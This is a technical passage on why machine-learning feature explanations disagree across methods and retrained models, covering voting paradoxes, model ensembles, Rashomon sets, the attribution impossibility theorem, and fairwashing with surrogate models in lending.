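Two of the three methods rank income above debt, two rank debt above age, and two rank age above income. Majority voting therefore produces a cycle, even though each method's ranking is consistent. This is Condorcet's paradox, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes for groups of voters.

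Any strict ranking the software prints must contradict two of the three methods on at least one pair of features. The Borda count gives all three features the same number of points, which suggests that they are equally important, although no method ranks them that way. The Kemeny–Young method scores the three original rankings equally, so the software has to break the tie somehow, perhaps by the order of the columns in the data file.

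Cycles are rare with only three features. Three methods can rank them in 216 ways, and only 12 of these produce a cycle. But an explanation with 20 features contains 1,140 groups of three, and a cycle in any of them is enough to cause a contradiction.

### Results that depend on the rule

Suppose one method gives two features scores of 10 and 8, and another gives them 1 and 2. What the developer does to the scores before averaging them determines which feature ranks higher.

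| Rule | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| Average the raw scores | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| Scale each method's scores to add up to 1, then average | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Scale each method's scores to run from 0 to 1, then average | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With raw scores, the method with the larger numbers dominates. Changing the second method's units so that its scores become 3 and 6 would put the second feature ahead, even though the model is the same. Rescaling removes this dependence on units, but the developer still has to choose between rules that give different results.

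Some of these rules can give misleading results when scores are negative. The refused applicant's SHAP scores add up to −7, so dividing by their sum reverses every sign. Scaling them to run from 0 to 1 gives 0.57 for income, 0 for debt and 1 for years in the job, so debt appears not to matter even though it was the main reason for the refusal. Pratama and Tseng scaled SHAP and LIME scores this way before averaging them, which is reasonable for absolute scores but not for signed ones.

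Different voting rules can also produce different rankings. Suppose three methods rank income first, debt second and age third, while two others rank debt first, age second and income third. Most of the methods put income above debt. But the Borda count, which here gives two points for first place and one for second, puts debt ahead by 7 to 6. Without age, first place is worth one point and income wins by 3 to 2. The Borda ranking of income and debt therefore depends on whether the explanation includes age. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) gives a similar example, in which one option beats every other by majority but loses the Borda count.

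No cleverer voting rule can avoid all these problems. Arrow's theorem, the subject of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem*, implies that with three or more features, no rule for combining rankings can meet all four of these conditions:

- It always produces a consistent ranking.
- It puts one feature above another whenever every method does.
- It orders any two features using only how the methods order those two.
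- It doesn't simply copy one method.

Averaging scores escapes the theorem by using more than the rankings, but it needs a common scale, which explanation methods don't have.

### Penalizing conflicting signs

*When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* proposes a way of combining methods that avoids cancellation. It averages each feature's position in the rankings, then worsens that average if the methods disagree about the sign:

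$$a_j=\frac{\sum_l w_{lj}\,r_{lj}}{\sum_l w_{lj}}\times(1+0.15\,n_j),\qquad w_{lj}=\frac{\sigma_l}{\sqrt{|m_l|\,|s_{lj}|}}$$

Here $s_{lj}$ is the score that method $l$ gives feature $j$, and $r_{lj}$ is the feature's rank by absolute score within that method. The method's scores have mean $m_l$ and standard deviation $\sigma_l$, and $n_j$ is the number of methods that disagree about the sign of feature $j$'s score. A lower $a_j$ means a more important feature.

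Suppose three methods all rank a feature first, with scores of $v$, $v$ and $-2v$. The plain average is zero, but this formula gives 1.15, so the feature stays at or near the top. Changing one method's units doesn't affect the result, because the positions and weights stay the same.

The formula has weaknesses, though. It produces a ranking without signs, so a reader can't see whether the methods disagreed about the direction of a feature's effect. A method's weight also grows without limit as its score for a feature approaches zero. Suppose two methods give a feature a score of 0.5 and rank it first, while a third gives it 0.0001 and ranks it tenth. If the methods have equal means and standard deviations, the third gets about 71 times the weight of each of the others. The feature's average position is then 9.8, even though two of the three methods ranked it first.

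The paper tested this ensemble of DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation on eight tabular datasets. An explanation counted as robust if slightly altering the input left the feature ranking much the same, and if this also held for similar inputs. The researchers also trained three networks on each dataset and checked whether low robustness predicted which inputs the networks would disagree on. The AUC columns show how well it did, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The table omits one dataset because its three networks never disagreed.

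| Dataset | Robust, sign-penalized | Robust, plain average | AUC, sign-penalized | AUC, plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beans | 74.6% | 93.0% | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| Cancer | 62.0% | 100.0% | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| White wine | 7.5% | 56.5% | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| Adult | 63.4% | 72.6% | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Bank | 65.2% | 44.6% | 0.67 | 0.39 |
| HELOC | 62.8% | 60.6% | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Ocean | 79.1% | 53.5% | 0.52 | 0.51 |

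The sign-penalized ensemble had a higher AUC than the plain average on four of the seven datasets, but its advantage was large only on Bank. It was also less robust on four. Neither AUC nor robustness measures whether the combined explanation is faithful to the model. The two ensembles also differ in their use of rankings and weights, so the penalty's contribution can't be determined without running the same formula with the penalty removed.

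### Reporting only what the methods agree on

Another repair is to report a claim only if every method supports it. Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, developed this rule for sets of separately trained models, but it also works for sets of explanation methods. The result is a partial order, in which some pairs of features have no ranking. For the refused applicant, the explanation would include that debt mattered most and lowered her score, that income came second, and that years in the job came third and raised her score. It would omit the direction of income's effect.

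Such an explanation can't contradict any of its members, but it may contain very little. In the three-way cycle above, the methods disagree about the order of every pair, so nothing remains of the ranking. *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021) compared explanations of individual transactions and found that SHAP and TreeInterpreter had 53% of their features in common, LIME and SHAP 41%, and LIME and TreeInterpreter 23.5%. Adding another method can shorten the list of agreed claims but can't lengthen it, and a single bad method can empty it.

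A milder option is to list the features that appear near the top of every explanation without ranking them. That would suit the loan model Pratama and Tseng studied, where SHAP and LIME agreed more closely on the top features than on their order.

Agreement isn't proof of faithfulness, either, since the discriminating bank's tax term misleads both the gradient and Integrated Gradients.

### Showing the disagreement

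A developer can also leave the explanations separate and show where they differ. *XALIGN* (2026), a visual tool, does this for LIME and two versions of SHAP. It marks the ranges of feature values where the methods disagree, so an analyst can investigate before accepting an explanation or acting on a prediction. *XALIGN* treats agreement across methods as a practical sign of robustness, but both versions of SHAP are designed to compute Shapley values, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement with LIME.

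*Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* criticizes methods that combine explanations for assuming that consensus is always desirable and achievable. But it also warns that without a way to resolve conflicts, using several methods produces "ambiguity rather than insight". The practitioners in Krishna and colleagues' study saw the conflicting explanations, and many still relied on habit or intuition.

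A quality measure could help them choose, but only if its score depends on the point in dispute. Rawal and colleagues propose a measure called AXE, which tests how well an explanation's top features predict the model's output. AXE selects those features by the absolute size of their importance scores, so it can't show whether the patient's body mass index raised or lowered the predicted risk.

Labelling each score in the explanation with what it measures would help the refused applicant more. She would see that her below-average income lowered her own score by 2 compared with the average applicant's, and that each additional $10,000 of income would raise it by 2. These two statements don't conflict, and she can learn from the second what she could change.

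## Combining explanations from many trained models

A bank that combines several explanation methods is still explaining only the one model it trained, and retraining can change that model's explanations. A model ensemble addresses this variation. The bank trains many models that differ only in an incidental choice such as the random seed, explains the same prediction under each one, and averages the explanations. The aim is retraining stability, which means that a second set of models trained on the same data should give nearly the same average.

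Averaging helps because the differences between models partly cancel. Suppose each model's scores are a part that all the models share plus an independent part of its own, and that the scores from two single models have correlation $r$. The averages from two separate sets of $M$ models then have correlation

$$\frac{Mr}{1+(M-1)r}$$

If $r$ is 0.25, this is 0.63 for sets of 5 models, 0.83 for sets of 15 and 0.97 for sets of 100.

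The gain depends on the models differing from one another. *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations* (2026) warns that a set of equally good models may contain many near-duplicates, which add computation but no benefit. That warning is about predictions, and models with similar predictions can still have different explanations, so a developer needs to check how much the explanations themselves vary.

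### The average explains the averaged model

Let $\bar f$ be the model whose output is the average of the outputs of $f_1,\dots,f_M$. As with SmoothGrad, the slope of the average is the average of the slopes:

$$\nabla\bar f(x)=\frac1M\sum_{k=1}^{M}\nabla f_k(x)$$

The average of the gradient explanations is therefore the gradient explanation of $\bar f$. The same holds for Integrated Gradients if every model uses the same baseline, because the method only averages slopes along a path and multiplies them by the change in each feature. It also holds for signed SHAP values if every model uses the same background data, because these values are averages of differences between predictions. Laberge and colleagues credit this result to Shaikhina and colleagues (2021).

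If the bank deploys $\bar f$, the average explanation is exactly right. If it deploys one of the members, the average describes a substitute model. Take two loan models from earlier, which give every real applicant the same score because everyone pays 40% of income in tax:

$$0.9\times\text{gender}+0.25\times\text{taxes}\qquad\text{and}\qquad0.9\times\text{gender}+0.1\times\text{income}$$

Their average is 0.9 × gender + 0.05 × income + 0.125 × taxes. Its explanation lists income and taxes, but neither original model uses both.

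Adding more models doesn't solve this problem. Under the assumptions above, the correlation between the ensemble's average scores and a single model's scores approaches $\sqrt r$ as the ensemble grows. With $r$ at 0.25, the average scores from two very large ensembles would be almost perfectly correlated with each other, but each would have a correlation of only about 0.5 with the deployed model's scores.

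The identity also requires the explanations to describe the same output that the ensemble averages. Suppose two models give approval probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.70, while averaging the log-odds and converting back gives 0.75. Averaged explanations of the log-odds are exact only for the second ensemble.

The identity no longer holds if we average absolute scores. If income contributes +0.4 in one model and −0.4 in another, its average absolute score is 0.4, but it contributes nothing in the averaged model. The identity also fails if we average ranks. Suppose three models give income scores of 9, 1 and 1, and debt scores of 1, 2 and 2. Income has the higher average score, but debt has the better average rank because it ranks first in two of the three models.

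### Ensembles that can abstain

Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, proposed deploying the whole ensemble and letting it decline to answer when its members are too divided. The procedure is as follows:

1. Train $n$ models with different random seeds, or on datasets that each leave out one example.
2. Count the votes for the two most popular classes.
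3. Test whether a split at least this uneven could easily come from a fair coin.
4. If the test's p-value is at most $\alpha$, return the winning class. Otherwise abstain.

For any input, the ensemble then has at most an $\alpha$ chance of returning a class other than the one most training runs would give. With two classes and the usual $\alpha$ of 0.05, an ensemble of 10 needs at least 9 matching votes to return a class, and an ensemble of 20 needs at least 15. An ensemble of 5 always abstains, because even a unanimous vote has a p-value of 0.0625.

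Black and colleagues tested seven datasets, mostly from finance and medicine. The table gives results for the five tabular datasets, using models that differed only in random seed. "Conflicts" is the share of test inputs on which at least two of 24 single models predicted different classes. The last two columns give the average overlap between the five most important features in two gradient explanations.

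| Dataset | Conflicts, single models | Abstentions, 10 models | Abstentions, 20 models | Overlap, same input, two models | Overlap, two inputs, same model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 57.0% | 29.1% | 16.5% | 27% | 20% |
| Adult | 8.7% | 4.3% | 2.4% | 83% | 46% |
| Seizure | 6.0% | 2.6% | 1.4% | 12% | 14% |
| Warfarin | 9.8% | 5.0% | 3.1% | 67% | 37% |
| Taiwanese Credit | 8.2% | 3.9% | 2.3% | 76% | 55% |

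No two selective ensembles predicted different classes for the same test input, although one could answer a case on which another abstained. On German Credit, the ensemble of 20 models was right on 66.4% of all cases and about 80% of those it answered. An ordinary ensemble that answered every case was right 74.7% of the time.

Models that make the same decisions can still have different explanations. Black and colleagues proved that two models can predict the same class everywhere and have unrelated slopes almost everywhere. Their construction starts with any bounded function that has the desired slopes. It shifts the function up until it is positive wherever the original model approves, and down until it is negative wherever the original model refuses. These shifts change the slopes only near the boundary between the two regions.

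Explanations therefore have to be compared directly. Single models' explanations agreed poorly on two datasets. On one of them, Seizure, two models' explanations of the same input had no more in common than one model's explanations of two different inputs. Averaging the models' gradients roughly doubled agreement on the main measures, and larger ensembles agreed more. Abstaining increased agreement further where abstentions were common, as on German Credit, but it did so by removing the unstable cases from the comparison.

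Black and colleagues explain these ensembles with averaged gradients, which describe the average score, but the ensembles decide by majority vote. If three models give approval probabilities of 0.51, 0.51 and 0.10, the vote is to approve, but the average is 0.37, which would mean refusal. A bank that wants an exact explanation should decide by the average score.

### Getting more from each training run

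In *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling*, Ley, Tang and colleagues (2023) found that plain averaging made explanations more consistent but often needed an impractically large number of networks. They used five financial datasets: German Credit, Adult Income, home-equity loans and two datasets of credit defaults. For each dataset, they trained 1,000 neural networks that differed only in their starting weights. They compared ensembles using gradients, SmoothGrad and DeepSHAP, a fast approximation to SHAP.

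They tried two ways of getting extra models cheaply. The first adds random noise to one layer of a trained network many times and averages the noisy copies. The second connects two trained networks by a curve through the space of weights:

$$w(t)=(1-t)^2w_1+2t(1-t)\theta+t^2w_2$$

Here $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the two networks' weights, and $t$ runs from 0 to 1. Further training finds a $\theta$ that keeps the loss low along the whole curve, so each point on it is another usable network. With the same number of trained networks, combining the two methods gave up to a fivefold improvement over plain averaging, without reducing test accuracy.

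Fivefold is the best case, and which method worked better depended on the dataset, the explanation method and the kind of model. Ley and colleagues also left out dropout and weight decay to avoid restricting how much the explanations varied, so it is uncertain how large the gains would be in an ordinary training pipeline. As with NoiseGrad, the noisy copies become part of the model being explained, so the average gradient is exact only if the bank also deploys those copies.

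### Averaging across different kinds of model

An ensemble can also combine different kinds of model. In *Beyond single-model XAI*, Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) averaged explanations from a neural network, a random forest (a collection of decision trees) and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an input the most common class among the training examples most like it. They used five tabular datasets and a different explanation method for each model, and scaled each model's vector of scores to length 1 before averaging.

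This average generally isn't the explanation of any averaged model, partly because of the scaling. If one model's scores are (10, 0) and another's are (0, 1), their plain average is (5, 0.5), which gives the first feature ten times the score of the second. If each model's scores are scaled before averaging, the two features have equal scores.

When one of the three models predicts the opposite class, Vascotto and colleagues reverse the signs of its scores before averaging. With two classes this is reasonable, since evidence for refusing a loan is evidence against approving it. But an applicant who sees only the average can't tell that one model would have decided her case differently. The three models also had equal weight in the average, even though their accuracies on the training data for home-equity loans were 76%, 80% and 86%.

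Vascotto and colleagues measured input robustness by comparing the explanations of similar inputs on which all three models kept their predictions. They didn't test whether the average stays the same after retraining, so their results don't add to the evidence from Black and Ley's experiments.

### A good model that the average hides

Laberge and colleagues showed how averaging can conceal a disagreement that matters. They generated 1,000 data points with four features and the target

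$$-8\cos(x_1-x_2)\cos(x_1+x_2)+1.5x_3$$

plus a little noise. The first two features play identical roles, and the fourth has no effect. They trained five neural networks, all accurate, with typical errors between 0.47 and 0.62 on a target whose standard deviation was 4.91. They then explained the predictions at a point where all four features equal $\pi/2$, so nothing about the point favors $x_1$ over $x_2$ either.

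The average SHAP values were 4.65 for $x_2$, 3.90 for $x_1$, 2.23 for $x_3$ and −0.15 for $x_4$, which suggests that $x_2$ matters more than $x_1$. Four of the five networks ranked $x_2$ above $x_1$, but the second most accurate network ranked $x_1$ above $x_2$. Both features scored 0.87 out of 1 on a standard measure of ranking consistency, which gave little sign of a problem.

The average explanation is still correct for the averaged model, which relies more on $x_2$ at this point. The averaged model also had an error of 0.42, lower than that of any of its members. The average explanation is misleading only if it is read as an explanation of the data, or of the fifth network if someone deploys that network.

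Their remedy is to apply the unanimity rule from the previous section to every sufficiently accurate model, and to leave out any feature whose sign the models disagree on. In this example, the rule keeps two statements, that $x_1$ matters more than $x_3$ and that $x_2$ does too. Any statement the rule keeps also holds for the average, because averaging can't change a sign or an order that every model agrees on. But a statement can hold for the average even if the rule doesn't keep it, as the order of $x_1$ and $x_2$ shows.

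For some kinds of model, there is no need to train a large sample to check for agreement. With linear models and squared error, the Rashomon set is an ellipsoid around the best-fitting weights $\omega_S$. Any quantity $a^T\omega$ that is a weighted sum of the weights then ranges over

$$a^T\omega_S\pm\sqrt{\varepsilon-\varepsilon_S}\;\sqrt{a^TA^{-1}a}$$

where $\varepsilon_S$ is the lowest possible error, $\varepsilon$ is the highest error allowed, and $A$ holds the average products of the features.

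Suppose a linear model has two features, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and the best weights are 0.8 and 0.5. A model counts as good if its error is within 0.01 of the lowest possible. An applicant has a value of 1 on both features, so each feature's score equals its weight. If the features are uncorrelated, the first score minus the second is between 0.16 and 0.44, so the first feature matters more in every good model. If their correlation is 0.95, the difference can be anywhere from −0.33 to 0.93. Both scores are still positive in every good model, so the explanation can show that both features helped her, but not which helped more.

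Laberge and colleagues applied the method to house prices, allowing about $200 of extra error on houses worth roughly $50,000 to $500,000. For the cheapest house, the best-fitting model gave the lack of a garage a clearly negative score, but the sign of that score varied among the good models, so the method left it out of the explanation. Allowing more error includes more models and leaves fewer statements to report. The researchers recommend choosing an allowance that could be raised slightly without losing many statements, though this still takes some judgment.

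### Why no ranking can do everything

Leaving some pairs of features unranked turns out to be hard to avoid. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that three reasonable requirements for a ranking can conflict. Let $\varphi_j(f)$ be the importance of feature $j$ in model $f$ over a whole dataset, such as its average absolute SHAP value. The requirements are:

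- **Faithful:** the ranking puts $j$ above $k$ whenever $\varphi_j(f)>\varphi_k(f)$.
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model in the set.
- **Complete:** for any two features, the ranking puts one above the other.

The theorem assumes that for any two features in a correlated group, at least one model in the set gives the first a higher score and at least one gives the second a higher score. Caraker and colleagues call this the Rashomon property. The proof is short:

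1. Choose two such features, $j$ and $k$, with model $f$ scoring $j$ higher and model $f'$ scoring $k$ higher.
2. A complete ranking has to put one of them first. Suppose it is $j$.
3. A stable ranking then puts $j$ first for $f'$ as well.
4. But $f'$ gives $k$ the higher score, so the ranking isn't faithful to $f'$. If the ranking puts $k$ first instead, it isn't faithful to $f$.

For example, one of the two loan models uses taxes but not income, and the other does the reverse, so no single ranking of the two features is right for both.

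Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, has verified the theorem with no assumption beyond the Rashomon property. It is still uncertain how often real models have that property. It holds if two features are perfectly interchangeable in the data and the training procedure treats them alike. Swapping their roles in a trained model then gives an equally accurate model with their scores swapped, so retraining is equally likely to rank either feature above the other.

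Correlation alone isn't enough to make the ranking of two features unstable, although the paper's summary describes ranking correlated pairs as a coin flip. On a breast cancer dataset, two measures of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 changed places 48% of the time, close to the 50% of a fair coin. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, did so 2% of the time. In a dataset of 32,581 loans, none of the three correlated pairs was unstable.

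### Results that need further assumptions

Caraker and colleagues also derived numerical results, using up to 16 axioms that Lean takes as given. One concerns gradient boosting, which builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors left by the earlier ones. If two features carry much the same information, whichever the first tree uses leaves less for the other to explain. The axioms imply that the first feature's importance exceeds the second's by a factor of

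$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

where $\rho$ is their correlation. At a correlation of 0.95, the predicted factor is 10.3. When Caraker and colleagues counted how often trained trees used each feature, the factor was between 1.3 and 2.6, depending on the depth of the trees. Lean can confirm that the formula follows from the axioms, but not that real trees satisfy them. Caraker and colleagues describe these formulas as order-of-magnitude predictions and fit a correction for the simplest trees.

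The mechanism also explains why a boosted model's many trees don't give the same protection as separately trained models. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) found that explaining one boosted model doesn't remove the instability caused by correlated features, and that explaining a single very large one makes it worse.

### How common the problem is

To measure how often feature rankings change, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 boosted models on each of 77 public datasets, changing only the random seed. They counted a dataset as unstable if at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 changed order in more than 10% of the models (at least three of the 20). By this standard, 52 datasets (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for those with 20 or more.

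The survey counts a dataset as unstable if it has a single unstable pair of features, even if both features are unimportant, so it doesn't show that 68% of datasets have unreliable top features. Caraker and colleagues call 68% a conservative lower bound, because a test with 20 models often misses a pair whose true rate is close to 10%. But a dataset can also be counted as unstable by chance. They calculate that a pair with a true rate of 5% has a 7.5% chance of being counted as unstable. If a dataset had 50 such pairs and they were independent, at least one would be counted as unstable about 98% of the time.

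The survey ranks features over whole datasets, so it doesn't directly show what an individual applicant would experience. The same researchers came closer with a simulation in which they generated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated kinds of income and trained 25 models. For 43.2% of the 6,602 applicants refused, the main reason for refusal differed between models.

### Averaging until features tie

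Caraker and colleagues propose giving up completeness. Their method, DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP), trains at least 25 models, averages each feature's absolute SHAP values over them, and reports indistinguishable features as tied. DASH doesn't change the deployed model, and its scores aren't an explanation of that model. They generally aren't the explanation of the averaged model either, because DASH averages absolute values.

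Averaging doesn't produce ties by itself. The proof that interchangeable features get equal scores assumes a perfectly balanced ensemble, in which each of them dominates equally often. In practice, their averages will differ slightly, and which one comes out higher is a coin flip however many models the bank trains. The software therefore needs a rule for declaring a tie. Caraker and colleagues use

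$$Z=\frac{|\bar\varphi_j-\bar\varphi_k|}{\hat\sigma/\sqrt M}$$

where $\hat\sigma$ is the standard deviation, across models, of the difference between the two scores. If $Z$ is below 1.96, the features are tied. Whether two features tie therefore depends on the size of the ensemble. If their true difference is 0.15 standard deviations, $Z$ will typically be about 0.75 with 25 models, which is a tie, and 2.1 with 200 models, which isn't.

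For features that do differ, a larger ensemble makes the order more reliable. If $\Delta$ is the true difference in average importance and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation across models, keeping the chance of the wrong order to 5% takes about

$$M=2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

models. Caraker and colleagues state that 25 models bring the rate of reversals below 1%, but some of their own results are less favorable. In one test on synthetic data, 25 models reduced it from 16–19% to 3–4%. For the two measures of tumour size, it was 45% with one model, 45% with ten, 30% with 25 and zero with 50. The zero is probably an artifact. There were only 50 models to draw from, so every ensemble of 50 would have been the same one. The formula calls for about 120 models for this pair.

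### Faithful to what?

A tie isn't faithful under the theorem's definition. If the deployed model gives income an importance of 0.5 and taxes 0.3, a faithful ranking has to put income first. But Caraker and colleagues give DASH's ties an unfaithfulness score of zero, because a tie doesn't put two features in the wrong order. They are using a weaker standard, under which a ranking must never contradict the model but may leave some features unordered.

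The theorem's completeness requirement matters only under the weaker definition, where a ranking could otherwise avoid contradiction by leaving a pair of features unranked. Under the stronger definition, a stable ranking would have to put income above taxes for one model and taxes above income for another, which is impossible even for an incomplete ranking.

DASH doesn't always meet even the weaker standard. Suppose income is more important than debt in 80% of training runs and less important in the other 20%. If the difference in importance follows a bell curve across runs, an average of 25 models will put debt first only about once in 75,000 attempts. This ranking is extremely stable but wrong about the deployed model one time in five. Laberge and colleagues' method would leave the pair unranked. Every statement they report is true of the deployed model, as long as that model is in their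 set of good models.

Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that DASH describes what a class of models tends to learn rather than what one model learned. For debugging a deployed model, they recommend reporting that model's own SHAP values alongside the average, with a warning that the ranking of correlated features may change after retraining.

Their theorem is about retraining and doesn't cover explanations that change when the input is altered. The two problems can occur separately. Both loan models are linear, so each gives every applicant the same gradient explanation, but retraining could replace one model with the other and so change that explanation. Conversely, suppose the data contain the ripple in $x+0.1\sin(50x)$ and every training run learns it. Averaging any number of these models gives the same function. Its gradient explanation doesn't change after retraining, but it is as sensitive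 to small changes in the input as a single model's.

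## Is it legitimate to explain a model other than the one deployed?

Suppose a bank refuses an applicant with one model and explains the refusal with another, because the second model's explanations are steadier. There is a simple argument that the bank hasn't explained its decision unless it has also compared the two models:

1. An explanation of a decision must be about the system that made it.
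2. A retrained, blurred or averaged model is a different system from the deployed one.
3. An explanation of a different system carries over only if someone has shown that the two systems are close in the respects the explanation describes.

Some researchers dispute that an explanation must describe the model that made the decision. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), which uses fake-review detection as its example, argues that matching a model's internals is not enough to make an explanation good. Users can find such an explanation opaque or arbitrary, and may get more from one that fits how people reason. But the paper also warns against explanations that have little to do with what the model did. If a bank tells a rejected applicant that her debt was the reason, she may spend a year paying it off. The bank will probably still refuse her if the deployed model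 barely uses debt, however clear the explanation was. To be useful to her, an explanation has to be true of the deployed model.

A retrained model is certainly a different system, and so is an average of many models. Blurring is less clear-cut, because a SmoothGrad score is also the deployed model's average slope near the application. The bank can truthfully report it as that average, though not as the slope at the application itself. An average over many trained models can't be reported as a property of the deployed model, because the other models weren't used in the decision.

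Most of the dispute is therefore about how to avoid explaining a substitute model, when we might want to explain one, and what would show that it is close enough to the deployed model.

### Deploying the retrained model

The bank can deploy the retrained model, so that the model it explains is also the one that makes the decisions. It can do the same with a model ensemble by basing decisions on the average score.

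This has a further advantage, because explanations of a smoother model can tell people more. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, asked when an explanation adds anything to the prediction itself. Let $\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}$ be all the models that the recipient considers possible after seeing the prediction, and $\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}$ those still possible after seeing the explanation too. The explanation is informative if

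$$\Pr_S\big(\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}|_S\subsetneq\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}|_S\big)>0$$

where $S$ is a random sample of inputs and $|_S$ means the predictions that those models could make on it. In words, the explanation must sometimes rule out predictions about other cases.

Günther and colleagues proved that gradient explanations are informative for linear models but completely uninformative if the model might also contain tiny wiggles. Take any possible model and any finite sample of other applicants. We can bend the model in a tiny region around our applicant until its slope there matches the explanation, without changing its prediction for anyone in the sample. The explanation therefore rules out no predictions for those people, and explaining any finite number of additional cases doesn't help. Gradients become informative if there is a limit on the slopes and on how fast they change,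 and the recipient knows that limit. Similarly, SHAP is informative for decision trees only if the depth of the trees is limited.

The rippled function from the first section shows the difference. If a function has slope $s$ and its curvature never exceeds $H$, a step of size $d$ changes the output by $sd$, give or take at most $Hd^2/2$. For the rippled function, $H$ is 250, so where the slope is 6, a step of 0.063 changes the output by 0.38 ± 0.49, which could be a rise or a fall. If retraining reduced $H$ to 4 and the slope to 1, the same step would change the output by 0.063 ± 0.008, and an applicant could rely on a rise.

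She could rely on it only if the smoother model made the decision. If the bank quoted the curvature limit of a smoothed copy but kept deciding with the original, her conclusion could easily be wrong. These theorems cover only tabular data. Being informative is also a weak requirement, since ruling out predictions in a tiny region is enough to meet it. Günther and colleagues call being informative necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation.

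Deploying the retrained model can't help applicants whom the old model refused, so the bank has to keep a copy of the old model to explain those refusals. Retraining also changes some outcomes. If the old model would have approved an applicant and the new one refuses her, the explanation she receives is true, but she has lost a loan partly because the bank wanted steadier explanations. The bank therefore has to justify the new model's decisions on their own merits.

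Often the company that owes the explanation can't retrain the model. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, describes an Austrian mobile phone operator that refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated assessment by another company, Dun & Bradstreet. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), the customer's credit score was actually good.

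Companies can also abuse the choice of which model to deploy. Hancox-Li (2020), in *Robustness in Machine Learning Explanations*, warned that an organization can choose, from many equally accurate models, the one whose explanations the public will find most acceptable. Every real applicant gets the same score from the loan model that uses taxes as from the one that uses income. If "income" sounds better than "taxes" in a refusal letter, the bank can deploy the income model. Its explanations would be perfectly faithful, so no test of faithfulness would reveal why the bank chose it.

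### Learning about the world

Someone who wants to understand loan defaults or a disease may not care which model a company deployed. Hancox-Li distinguished four things an explanation can be about: how a model behaves near one input, how it behaves overall, what change to an input would change the outcome, and how it captures real patterns in the world. Agreement among many models counts as evidence about real patterns.

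The idea comes from the philosophy of science, and philosophers often trace it to the biologist Richard Levins. Scientific models rest on simplifying assumptions that may be false. If models with different assumptions lead to the same result, the result probably doesn't depend on any one of those assumptions. Philosophers call a theorem derivationally robust if scientists can derive it in several ways that are at least partly independent. Hancox-Li applied the same test to explanations of machine-learning models.

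Agreement between models is stronger evidence when their errors are independent. Suppose three models each have a 20% chance of being wrong about whether a feature matters. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong 0.8% of the time and all three are right 51.2% of the time, so a unanimous answer has only a 1.5% chance of being wrong. Now suppose there is a 15% chance that a flaw in their shared data makes all three wrong, and that otherwise each is independently wrong 5.9% of the time. Each model is still wrong 20% of the time, but a unanimous answer now has a 17.5% chance of being wrong.

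Hancox-Li left open whether equally accurate models count as independent. Models that differ only in random seed share their data, features and architecture, so their agreement rules out little more than the seed as the cause of the result. If a bank's loan officers discriminated against women, every model trained on their decisions might rely on gender. Their reliance on gender would reflect a real pattern in the officers' decisions, but that pattern might have nothing to do with who repays.

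Some philosophers object that even a robust theorem rests on theoretical assumptions rather than evidence. Hancox-Li replied that this is less of a worry for machine-learning models, because developers build them from data. That is true, but using the same data many times doesn't provide new evidence.

*Rashomon in the Streets* (2025), a study of models that predict actions in autonomous driving, proposes asking what reasons a good model could have for a prediction, instead of why a particular model made it. This is a reasonable research question, but it doesn't answer the original objection, because the reasons a good model could have may not be the reasons this bank refused this applicant.

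### Measuring the gap

A defender of substitutes can also point out that all explanations simplify. LIME explains a complicated model by fitting a simple one, so a ban on substitutes would rule out LIME as well. On this view, a substitute is acceptable if someone measures how far it departs from the deployed model. The argument is sound in principle, but it depends on measuring the right differences between the two models.

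Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, showed how a dishonest company could exploit the wrong measure. They trained random forests that treated groups unequally, then searched for surrogates (simple models that copy another model's decisions) that looked fairer. Their surrogates were short lists of if-then rules, and the search minimized

$$(1-\beta)\times\text{disagreement}+\beta\times\text{unfairness}+\lambda\times\text{number of rules}$$

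Unfairness here is the difference between two groups' rates of favorable predictions. On Adult Income, a census dataset, the forest's gap between men and women was 13 percentage points. The chosen rule list agreed with 90.8% of the forest's predictions but had a gap of only 5.8 points. A separate auditing tool ranked gender as the second most influential feature in the forest and the least influential in the rule list. On criminal records from Florida, the racial gap was 17 points in the forest and 8 in the rule list, but the rule list agreed with only 74.8% of the forest's predictions, so an auditor who checked agreement should have rejected it.

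Explaining one decision at a time made deception easier, because the surrogate only had to match the forest on that decision. For each of 2,634 women to whom the forest gave the unfavorable prediction, the search found a rule list that made the same prediction for her and had no gender gap among similar people.

*Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) repeated the attack on more datasets and kinds of model. The table shows how well logistic regressions agreed with the original models when the regressions had to be at most half as unfair as the originals. The agreement figures hold for four definitions of unfairness, while the gaps use the definition above.

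| Dataset and groups compared | Gap in the original models | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Adult Income, gender | 16–17 points | above 92% |
| Bank Marketing, age | 9–10 points | above 96% |
| COMPAS, race | 24–28 points | above 81% |
| Default Credit, sex | 2–3 points | above 90% |

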